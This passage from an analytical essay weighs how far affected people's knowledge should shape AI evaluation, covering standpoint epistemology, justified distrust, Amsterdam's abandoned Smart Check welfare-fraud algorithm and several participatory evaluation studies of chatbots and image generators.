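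Giving the affected people's claims extra weight deals with that problem. Suppose ten claimants say the benefits tool penalises fluctuating illness, while the overall error rate looks normal. An agency that only counts complaints would treat ten among thousands of applications as negligible, but one that gives them extra weight would break down the results by type of illness and check the old decisions against new medical evidence. Tilton and Toole defend this approach and stress that it requires more inquiry. When someone well placed to know makes a surprising claim, the listener should find out why they think so.

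Defenders of deference think that sometimes the listener should simply accept the claim. Tilton and Toole discuss an example from Pearlman and Williams, in which a non-binary person says that whimsical signs on all-gender toilets, such as mermaids or aliens, are harmful. Pearlman and Williams think a listener who is not non-binary should believe this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because the speaker has relevant expertise, much as a climate scientist does.

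Tilton and Toole reply that people who defer to climate scientists save time by doing so but could in principle learn the science themselves. Many calls for deference to marginalised people assume instead that outsiders can never understand. Tilton and Toole reject that assumption, partly because it gives outsiders an excuse for not trying. A listener who defers also cannot explain the judgment or apply it to a new case, and deference leaves the people who suffer injustice to do the work of understanding it.

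This last argument also applies well to organisations. A developer who defers to the ten claimants might remove the rule that harmed them without asking why it did. The developer could then repeat the fault in a tool for assessing mental illness, where good days are just as misleading.

Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that organisations that defer to whoever is in the room can end up following a group's most advantaged members, which he calls elite capture. Táíwò, a Black philosophy professor, recalls a journalist who offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". The story was about a kind of poor neighbourhood that he had not grown up in either. Much of what made his life different from the lives of people there had also put him in a position to be offered the story.

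Táíwò concedes that deferring is often better than what came before, when powerful people did not listen at all. This is a fair defence of deference as a stopgap, since an agency that has ignored claimants for years and has a week to decide whether to suspend a tool may do better to take their word than to rely on its own instincts. But an agency with more time can look into the claim and talk to people who were not consulted, so the defence is weak when deference is a settled policy.

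Táíwò finds an alternative in Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in April 2014. Within about a month, residents reported discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents worked with outside scientists, handed out sample kits to neighbours and had the water tested. The results exposed an official report that had kept lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples.

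Neither side in this partnership deferred to the other. Residents could tell from the water's colour and smell that something was wrong, and they gave the scientists the question and the samples, but they needed a laboratory to measure the lead. The official who oversaw the change of supply was African American, like many of the residents, but this shared identity was not enough to protect them. Flint is a single case in which the residents turned out to be right, so it cannot show how often they would be, but it does show how to check.

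### When hardship lowers expectations

Standpoint epistemology seems to assume that hardship teaches people something, but hardship can also mislead them. *Feminist Social Epistemology* describes women who have absorbed false beliefs about who is responsible for rape, and so blame themselves for having been raped. Táíwò, writing partly about his own trauma, says that "oppression is not a prep school" and thinks that suffering damages people more often than it educates them.

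A less obvious version of the problem arises when people adjust their wishes to the little they can get. Philosophers call the resulting wishes *adaptive preferences*. The social theorist Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in Aesop's fable, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Someone who has always waited months for benefits may regard a nine-week delay as normal and tell a researcher that they are satisfied with the tool.

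This is a problem for any test that relies on people's own account of their losses. If a wrong flag was nine times as bad for eligible applicants in Group A as a correct result was good, the benefits tool had to be right for 90% of them. It was right for only 80%, so it failed. But if years of poor service have taught these applicants to count a wrong flag as only three times as bad, the tool has to be right for only 75% of them. The same tool would then pass because the agency had lowered its applicants' expectations.

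The achievement thesis is part of the reply, because claimants who compare experiences may discover that other offices pay within a week and that what they thought was normal was a local failure. It also helps to separate people's reports of what happened from their verdicts on it. Someone with low expectations can still say accurately how long they waited and what they went without. Asking about those facts is therefore more reliable than asking only how satisfied people are.

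Lowered expectations also distort answers in a predictable direction, because they make bad treatment seem acceptable. Evaluators therefore have reason to discount satisfaction, but not complaints, among people whom an agency has long treated badly. If someone who expects very little still objects, the evaluator should probably take the objection more seriously. Similar caution applies to people who blame themselves for a refusal, since they will not report it as a fault in the system.

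Experts can easily abuse this reply by accepting every complaint and dismissing every favourable opinion as the product of oppression. Tilton and Toole accept that marginalised people can be mistaken about their own situation, but warn against assuming this whenever those people disagree with a progressive consensus. A claimant who has dealt with both the benefits tool and the officials it replaced may prefer the tool because the officials were rude and arbitrary. That could be a sound comparison, and the evaluator has to ask the claimant before deciding otherwise.

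### Distrust aimed at the wrong target

People with good reason to distrust an institution can also misjudge a tool it uses. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Allegheny County's screening tool narrowed the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and White children. A Black parent who reasonably distrusts the county might still oppose the tool, and if the county dropped it as a result, the gap could widen again.

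D'Cruz acknowledges the merit of this objection in *Trust and Distrust*, taking from Karen Jones the idea that distrust "spills over" from its original target to others nearby. Distrust can also persist after someone comes to believe the other party is trustworthy, and it leads people to interpret even good behaviour as a trick. None of these tendencies depends on whether the distrust was justified at the start.

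Doubts about someone's goodwill justify wider distrust than doubts about their competence. If I doubt an electrician's competence at wiring, I may still let them fix the plumbing, but if I think they don't care whether my house burns down, I have reason not to hire them for anything. Similarly, a claimant who believes the agency is short of statisticians should wait for a good outside evaluation of its tool, while one who believes the agency wants to get rid of them has reason to worry about any tool it buys, because the agency will decide what the tool is for.

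*Humble Machines* shows how an institution's attitude can get into the software itself. Suppose the agency pays without further checks only if an applicant is likely enough to be eligible. Let *q* be the chance that they are, *W* the cost that the agency assigns to paying someone ineligible, and *R* the cost it assigns to holding up someone eligible. Paying at once has the lower expected cost if (1 − *q*)*W* is less than *qR*, which means:

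*q* > *W*/(*W* + *R*)

If the agency counts a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, it needs to be more than 50% sure that an applicant is eligible. If it counts a wrongful payment as nine times worse, it needs to be more than 90% sure. In Group A, 80% of applicants are eligible, so if the agency knows nothing else about an applicant from that group, they fall short of the 90% threshold and are under suspicion until they produce evidence in their favour.

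An agency that overestimates fraud is more likely to suspect eligible applicants. Suppose that a missing signature is twice as common on ineligible applications as on eligible ones. If one applicant in five is ineligible, someone who forgets to sign still has a two-in-three chance of being eligible. If the agency wrongly assumes that half of all applicants are ineligible, it will put that chance at one in three. It will also flag more people, and may take the number of flags as proof that fraud is as common as it thought.

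Knowles and colleagues call such systems "distrustful", and propose that the public distrusts AI because people fear that it will wrongly mark them as untrustworthy. They have not tested this theory, and surveys would have to show how much distrust it explains. But the arithmetic partly rebuts the charge that this distrust is misdirected. An agency's suspicion of claimants can determine the cut-off and the starting assumptions, so a claimant who distrusts the agency has a relevant reason to distrust this tool. That reason would carry little weight if an independent body had chosen and published the tool's settings.

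*Reasons to Renounce Distrust* (D'Cruz, 2017) describes distrust as a protective stance, a refusal to put something one cares about into another's hands. Suspicion is enough to prompt it, even if the person predicts no particular failure. A claimant who would rather have an official read their file is protecting their income, and doesn't have to prove that the software is inaccurate. But the claimant's refusal is weak evidence of inaccuracy, because suspicion alone can prompt it. It gives the agency a reason to investigate and to offer better evidence, and the investigation may show that the software is accurate.

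Someone still has to make the first move if trust is to recover. D'Cruz warns that unwarranted distrust insults people and can make them less trustworthy, and suggests renouncing it by entrusting others with something valuable, even while still doubtful. But D'Cruz is wary of Gandhi's view that brave people disdain distrust, because it may expose people in more precarious positions to danger. An agency can survive a wrongful payment more easily than a claimant can survive a wrongful refusal, so it makes more sense for the agency to go first than to ask claimants to give the tool a chance.

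*Humble Machines* therefore places the duty of humility on the organisations that build and use these systems. They should give proper weight to the harm of distrusting an honest person, which in the formula means raising *R*. A benefits agency could do this by paying first and checking later when the evidence is unclear. Some people would then receive money they were not entitled to, and taxpayers could reasonably object if the sums were large. Setting *R* is a political choice, though many agencies make it without saying so.

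### What knowledge of harm entitles people to decide

The argument applies most directly to setting the criteria, one of the three decisions about an AI system. People with much to lose from a benefits tool are well placed to say which harms to test for, and Harding's point about shared assumptions explains why a panel of similar experts may miss some. This supports giving them a real part in writing the criteria and presuming that a harm they identify belongs on the list until someone shows otherwise. It does not support excluding everyone else, since taxpayers and claimants with different conditions also have relevant knowledge.

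The argument supports giving extra weight to affected people's evidence within a shared investigation of whether a system meets the criteria. Claimants can report failures that don't appear in the agency's records, and can say whether a proposed measure captures what happened to them. But they are no better placed than others to calculate an error rate or judge whether a sample is large enough. Flint's residents needed the laboratory to test their water. A certificate based only on claimants' impressions would be as incomplete as one that ignored them.

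The third decision, whether anyone uses the system, differs from the first two because knowing about harm does not give someone the right to make it. An epidemiologist may know more than anyone else about the harm that smoking does, but that knowledge does not give them a right to ban cigarettes. The same is true of people who know about harm because they have suffered it. Táíwò says his own survival does not give him "a special right to speak, to evaluate, or to decide for a group". A software supplier's expertise doesn't give it that right either, so this is not a reason to leave the decision with suppliers, who usually make it.

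Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues want the public to have real opportunities to reject AI systems, for example through "People's Councils". They may be right, but their argument about justified distrust does not show that people should have a veto. That requires a further premise about authority, such as that nobody should be subject to a power they have no say over, or that people may refuse a serious risk that others impose to benefit themselves. Those premises would apply even to a claimant who knew only that the agency meant to use the tool on them.

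## The Amsterdam welfare algorithm that experts approved and recipients' representatives opposed

In March 2022, a council that represented benefit recipients told the city of Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The city's privacy bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead. Such disputes seldom leave much evidence, but Amsterdam tested the algorithm at length and let journalists examine the results.

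### The childcare benefits scandal

The city was working in the aftermath of a national scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay these benefits, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). It falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the authority had used an algorithm to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The algorithm gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship, according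 to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

To make amends, the government chose to believe the parents' accounts, because it assumed that the tax authority's records of its letters to them were incomplete. About 44,000 people received compensation. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. NRC cited seven insiders and internal documents. By then, government auditors had found the records accurate. The finance ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, the government compensated parents without checking their cases, as it had earlier accused them without checking.

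Amsterdam's officials also knew that Rotterdam had been forced to suspend its own welfare fraud algorithm. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's system was biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test for such bias. Amsterdam intended to test for it from the start.

### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 past investigations

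The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. Officials projected that the system would keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

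The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, and adds them together. Staff can therefore see what raised a particular score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

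The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, staff had decided which cases were "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn the same suspicion. Second, the cases were unrepresentative. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

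The city then had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

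Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Officials decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because they thought that measure had too much to do with the model's efficiency.

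That choice was considerate, but it would not have treated people whose applications were in order equally. The table implies that staff thought about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating, and about 60% of the non-Dutch. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant who needed none. An honest applicant would probably have preferred the measure in the bottom row.

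### The approvals and the objection

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved. It also assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights, and the *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists these assessments. These reviews covered much of what is in the European and OECD principles.

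The Participation Council did not approve. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from groups that represented them, and it advised the city on welfare and work. City staff presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021, and two further meetings failed to persuade it. In its letter of March 2022, the council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three objections:

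- Some inputs, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The Participation Council won its largest concessions on the model's inputs. The developers reduced their number and removed age and other variables that might introduce bias. They took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but they still ran every application through the model. They improved transparency by putting Smart Check on the public register in 2023. Democratic control hardly improved before the pilot, since the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought that officials were informing the city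 council rather than asking it to decide. The city refused the Participation Council's main request, which was to stop the project.

The letter called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A low rate of fraud makes any screening tool less useful. If a tool catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, then out of 1,000 applications it catches 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones but also flags about 48 honest applicants. About two out of three flags are therefore wrong.

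The city could reply that Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers were already screening everyone. A tool that sent fewer honest people to investigators would reduce the intrusion that worried the council. This would be a good reply if the tool worked, but nobody knew in March 2022 whether it would.

### What the first tests found and how reweighting works

In May 2022, two months after the letter, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff investigated the flagged applications again to see which flags were correct, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Leaving out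 direct information about nationality and gender had not prevented these differences.

The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the analysts used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts when a model learns. Suppose the past cases include 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. The analysts would then make the opposite adjustment to the cases that needed no investigation, so those also total 50 in each group. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts who needs investigation, and inputs that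 mainly stand in for nationality lose much of their influence on the score.

Amsterdam weighted its data in this direction, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting did not correct any doubtful labels in the past cases, and the city applied it only to nationality. The original model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and this gap widened after reweighting, which the city had not checked for. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, as it had to if the groups differed in how often they needed investigation.

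Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023 and objected. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The experts were therefore not unanimous, and de Zwart's conclusion was close to the Participation Council's.

### The 2023 pilot

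The pilot ran for several months in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the results could affect people's benefits. Smart Check took over the first screening, and an employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation.

The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but according to Lighthouse it increased them and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

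Lighthouse offers a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. Over half of the training cases had been investigation-worthy, so the model predicted far more problems than ordinary applications contain, and the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that would not necessarily have corrected the change in the direction of the bias, which is harder to explain.

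Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it describes its methods and includes the underlying totals. Its journalists had to rely on the city, which ran their tests on confidential records and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But officials altering the figures would have been unlikely to make their own project look worse.

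It may be fair to call the pilot's results on bias "inconclusive", because 1,600 applications is a small sample for judging a 22% gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Lighthouse found reversals for most of the groups it examined, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the groups overlap. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. This was statistically reasonable, but real applicants would have borne the risk.

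In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the recipients' representatives saw

The Participation Council warned of discrimination before the city tested the model on new applications, and the tests did find it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said afterwards that this danger was one reason the group had opposed the pilot. But the warning was general, and its example was age, which the developers removed, while the tests found bias by nationality and gender. After the childcare scandal, nobody needed special knowledge to suspect that a Dutch fraud algorithm might discriminate. One correct warning is therefore weak evidence that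 recipients predict such failures better than experts do.

The council's stronger contribution was to ask whether the city should be profiling applicants at all. Even if the pilot had found identical error rates for every group, the city would still have been scoring thousands of people to find a few irregular applications, and someone would have had to decide whether that was acceptable. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports a similar conclusion by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who examined fairness tests for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts found that such tests in general can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for it.

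Van der Vliet and other advocates also wanted the city to deal instead with the rising cost of living, the paperwork needed to keep a benefit, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The expert reviews assessed a fraud-screening tool, so whether the money could be better spent was largely outside their scope.

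De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. If so, the council's opposition is little evidence of this particular model's quality, since it would have opposed a good one too. But people can object to profiling on principle without knowing a model's error rate, and the members' experience of investigations was relevant to how much harm a wrong flag does.

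It is less clear how many of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients agreed with the council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council, reports that in the city's 2023 surveys of people who had applied for welfare, between 81% and 93% gave good marks for friendliness, respect and trust in the city. The surveys did not cover Smart Check, and someone who finds a caseworker friendly may still not want an algorithm to score them. But the results suggest that the council's distrust of the city may not have been typical.

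### Back to the caseworkers

Groot Wassink ended the project because of the pilot's results, 20 months after the recipients' representatives had objected to it. Testing exposed faults in the model that neither the experts nor the representatives had identified, and most of the early testing put no applicant at risk. If the city had relied only on the experts' approval, it might have kept using the model for years.

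Smart Check is good evidence that a system can pass many expert reviews and still fail its own tests. It is better evidence than Rotterdam's algorithm because Amsterdam tried much harder to be fair. It can't show how often such reviews fail, whether a model with better training data and a higher cut-off would have worked, or whether the Participation Council should have had a veto. Stopping in March 2022 would have spared the applicants in the pilot, but the city might then never have published a comparison of the algorithm with its caseworkers.

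That comparison makes the decision to stop less satisfying, because the city went back to a process that, by its own analysis, was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials. Groot Wassink required certainty that the system did not discriminate, a condition the caseworkers could not have met either.

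Stopping the pilot was still defensible, because it had shown no gain in accuracy to justify the risk. The Participation Council had not been defending the old process either. When journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said it existed. But the city's next steps were inconsistent, because its draft letter describes a second employee checking each decision and optional training on prejudice, but no regular measurement of whom caseworkers wrongly flag. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

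The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the advisory system was not working properly. In its published decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) did not explain what had gone wrong, but said that it would consult organisations representing recipients while it prepared a replacement.

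## What tests designed with affected communities find

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check, but officials chose the measure of fairness and the city's analysts ran the tests. In *participatory evaluation*, affected people help choose what to test, how to test it or how to score the results. Supporters expect this to reveal faults that experts overlook. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes designing audit tools with educators in Hawai‘i, cites several studies in which users found such faults. To show that the community's involvement changed what the tests found, however, researchers must also run a standard test on the same system, and recent projects seldom do.

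### Five steps in building a test

Suppose that people with disabilities help to test the invented benefits tool. The work has five steps:

1. Choosing what to test. Claimants ask whether the tool treats fluctuating illness fairly, which the agency had not planned to check.
2. Writing the cases. They describe realistic applications from people who have good and bad days.
3. Defining a good answer. They decide that the tool should not flag an application merely because two medical reports describe different days.
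4. Scoring. Claimants, officials or a computer program compare the tool's outputs with that definition.
5. Returning the results. The agency shows claimants what the test found while it can still change the tool or drop it.

People may have a say in only one step of a test. Claimants who only score the outputs have to apply someone else's idea of a good answer. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that this has happened in speech technology, where many measures capture the wrong thing. Research on devices that speak for disabled people, for example, has concentrated on speed. Teleki and colleagues propose asking users what they meant to convey and listeners what they understood, then judging the gap by criteria the users set.

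Three recent projects divide the steps differently. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tests health chatbots in India using a process called Samiksha. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) tests pictures of objects that matter to particular communities. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that lets a community report on its own conversations with a chatbot.

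| Step | Samiksha | Image rubrics | MonitrLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Health organisations suggest topics | Researchers who belong to each community choose the objects | Students choose which conversations to report |
| Writing the cases | Paid data workers write questions | Researchers write the prompts | Students use ChatGPT as they normally would |
| Defining a good answer | Researchers condense the organisations' advice into four criteria | Researchers turn participants' comments into yes/no criteria | Students judge success by their own goals |
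| Scoring | Data workers, and two AI models | Researchers, and one AI model | Students rate conversations; researchers classify the failures |
| Returning the results | Researchers plan further consultation | Participants' role ends with the workshop | Students can view and delete their own reports |

### Samiksha's health questions

Many tests of medical AI use exam questions, which some developers translate from English for use in other countries. The Samiksha test is based instead on what people in India might ask. Between June and August 2025, researchers from Microsoft Research India, the data-work organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They drew eight topics from the interviews, including maternal health and care of older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

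Fifteen data workers wrote 810 questions, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In one, a woman who had a caesarean six years ago wants a vaginal birth this time and asks about the risks. In another, older women in the family say that mothers should breastfeed immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevent it. In a third, a person with diabetes doesn't feel like taking tablets. Exam questions seldom include relatives who disagree with the doctor or patients who dislike the treatment, so the data workers broadened the range of situations in the test.

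The researchers asked the questions of three language models, Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared the answers in pairs and recorded spoken explanations of their choices. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M did the same job as automated judges.

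In the paired comparisons, human judges ranked Qwen3 first overall, while GPT-4o as a judge ranked Sarvam-M first. Sarvam-M, also used as a judge, ranked Qwen3's answers above its own. All the judges ranked Llama last. The choice of judge changed which model came first, but this is not evidence that community questions or criteria change the ranking, because every judge saw the same answers to the same questions. Hamna and colleagues did not compare their results with the models' scores on a standard medical test.

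The health organisations wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details before it answered, and to consider the user's family and social circumstances. But the test allowed only one question and one answer, and the researchers reduced the advice to four criteria that would suit almost any chatbot. The community's influence is much easier to see in the test's questions than in the criteria.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. The data workers found it hard to judge, and the researchers had no set of correct answers for them to consult. Hamna and colleagues explain that writing such answers takes a lot of expert time and that many of the questions have no single right answer. The second reason is plausible for a question about how to persuade a father to eat less salt, but much less so for one about whether papaya leaves help with dengue. A clear and reassuring answer could win the comparison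 and still be dangerous. The researchers recommend separate criteria for experts to judge accuracy and safety.

The questions are also a limited sample of what people need. All fifteen writers were between 19 and 36 and already used chatbots regularly, and they mostly wrote about less urgent problems. The researchers' examples influenced them too. Several wrote about rat bites after seeing a sample question about snakebite.

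### Rubrics for a snake boat, a saree and a guide cane

Johnson and colleagues worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Each group considered two objects. The Kerala group's were the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long "snake boat" that crews race at festivals. In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs, or heard descriptions of them. They discussed whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and listed the features that mattered most.

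The researchers turned these comments into a *rubric* for each object, a list of yes/no criteria. The boat's rubric has ten criteria. For example, the boat must be long and narrow, with a stern that ends in a straight point angled slightly upward, and its rowers must sit in pairs facing the stern. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

A researcher who had run the workshops then applied each rubric to 50 new images, ten from each of five image generators. The table gives the number that passed out of ten:

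| | GPT Image-1 | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flux.1 Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kasavu saree | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 29 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

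The rubrics also show why images failed. GPT Image-1's errors on the drum were mostly decoration added to its body. The other generators left out the black circular membrane on the drumheads, which the instrument needs for its characteristic tone. These details are more useful to a developer than a single score.

GPT Image-1 won easily, even though the researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Flux more detailed prompts to help them. But it was the newest of the five models and might have won on any measure. The researchers did not score the same images with a standard measure, so nobody can tell whether the community's criteria changed the ranking.

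There is better evidence that the criteria included details an automated method would miss. Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille, required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its guide cane rubric required a red band, although participants explained that red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. Its drum rubric omitted the membrane. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, but allowed silk as well as cotton.

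This comparison covers the rubrics' wording, not the scores they would produce. GPT-4o is also a weak baseline, since a book on South Indian instruments would mention the membrane. Participants' preferences are harder to look up than facts like this. Blind participants wanted images to show notetakers with braille keyboards to emphasise tactile culture, although some real notetakers have ordinary keyboards. However, the final rubric accepts both.

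The rubrics can be stricter than the people whose views shaped them. Kerala participants accepted four of the 16 boat images they saw in the workshops, counting those that needed improvement, but only one met the rubric. Requiring an image to meet every criterion makes passing much harder. An image with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. For the generated boats, one criterion nearly decided the result, because only one image in 50 had the right stern. The finding that no generator can draw an acceptable snake boat therefore depends on treating the stern as essential.

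### Students' reports on ChatGPT

Samiksha and the image rubrics test models on cases prepared in advance, whereas MonitrLLM collects cases from ordinary use. For two weeks, 26 students at a university in the northeastern United States used ChatGPT as usual and chose which conversations to report. For each one, they filled in a short form about what they had wanted and how it had gone, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and attached a link to the conversation. They sent in 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them because some links had stopped working.

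Average satisfaction was high, at 4.19, yet 45 of the conversations (23%) failed. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's own note or rating showed that they had not achieved their goal. The most common problem was that ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant. Of the conversations in which the student asked a follow-up question, 30% failed, compared with 12% of those that ended after one answer. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that about a tenth of the material was inaccurate. A company that looked only at ratings and conversation length would probably count that conversation as a success.

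Ojewale and colleagues say that average satisfaction conceals the failures, as averages generally do. A simple count of the ratings would have been a warning, since one conversation in five scored 3 or less. The students' notes add more than the failure rate because they explain what went wrong. The link between failure and follow-up questions is also useful, but it does not show that long conversations cause failure, since people ask again when an answer is bad and hard tasks take longer.

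The study tested only ChatGPT, so it could not rank models, and the researchers did not run a standard test on the same tasks. The 23% failure rate covers only the conversations students reported, which were those they thought worth reflecting on. The researchers, rather than the students, designed the form and the categories of failure. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of their idea of community evaluation, in which the community would decide what to measure.

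The method suits people who use a chatbot themselves. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how someone interacts with a personalised tool, and full transcripts help fill that gap. But a benefits applicant never sees the exchange between an official and the agency's software, so they have no transcript to attach. They could report the decision and its consequences, but the agency would have to supply the rest.

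Someone also has to combine the reports and act on them. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), user-driven audits have mostly been small case studies, and researchers have struggled to combine people's feedback and turn it into action. Other communities are free to adapt MonitrLLM's software, but Ojewale and colleagues point out that a community also needs the standing to make an institution respond.

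### What community auditors notice and miss

Researchers can rarely tell which faults participants overlooked, because they do not know all the faults themselves. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a fault. They invited 21 people to workshops at the University of Glasgow in late 2025 to audit two programs that rank search results from Wikipedia. One program matches keywords, and the other, MonoT5, uses a neural network to estimate what the searcher means.

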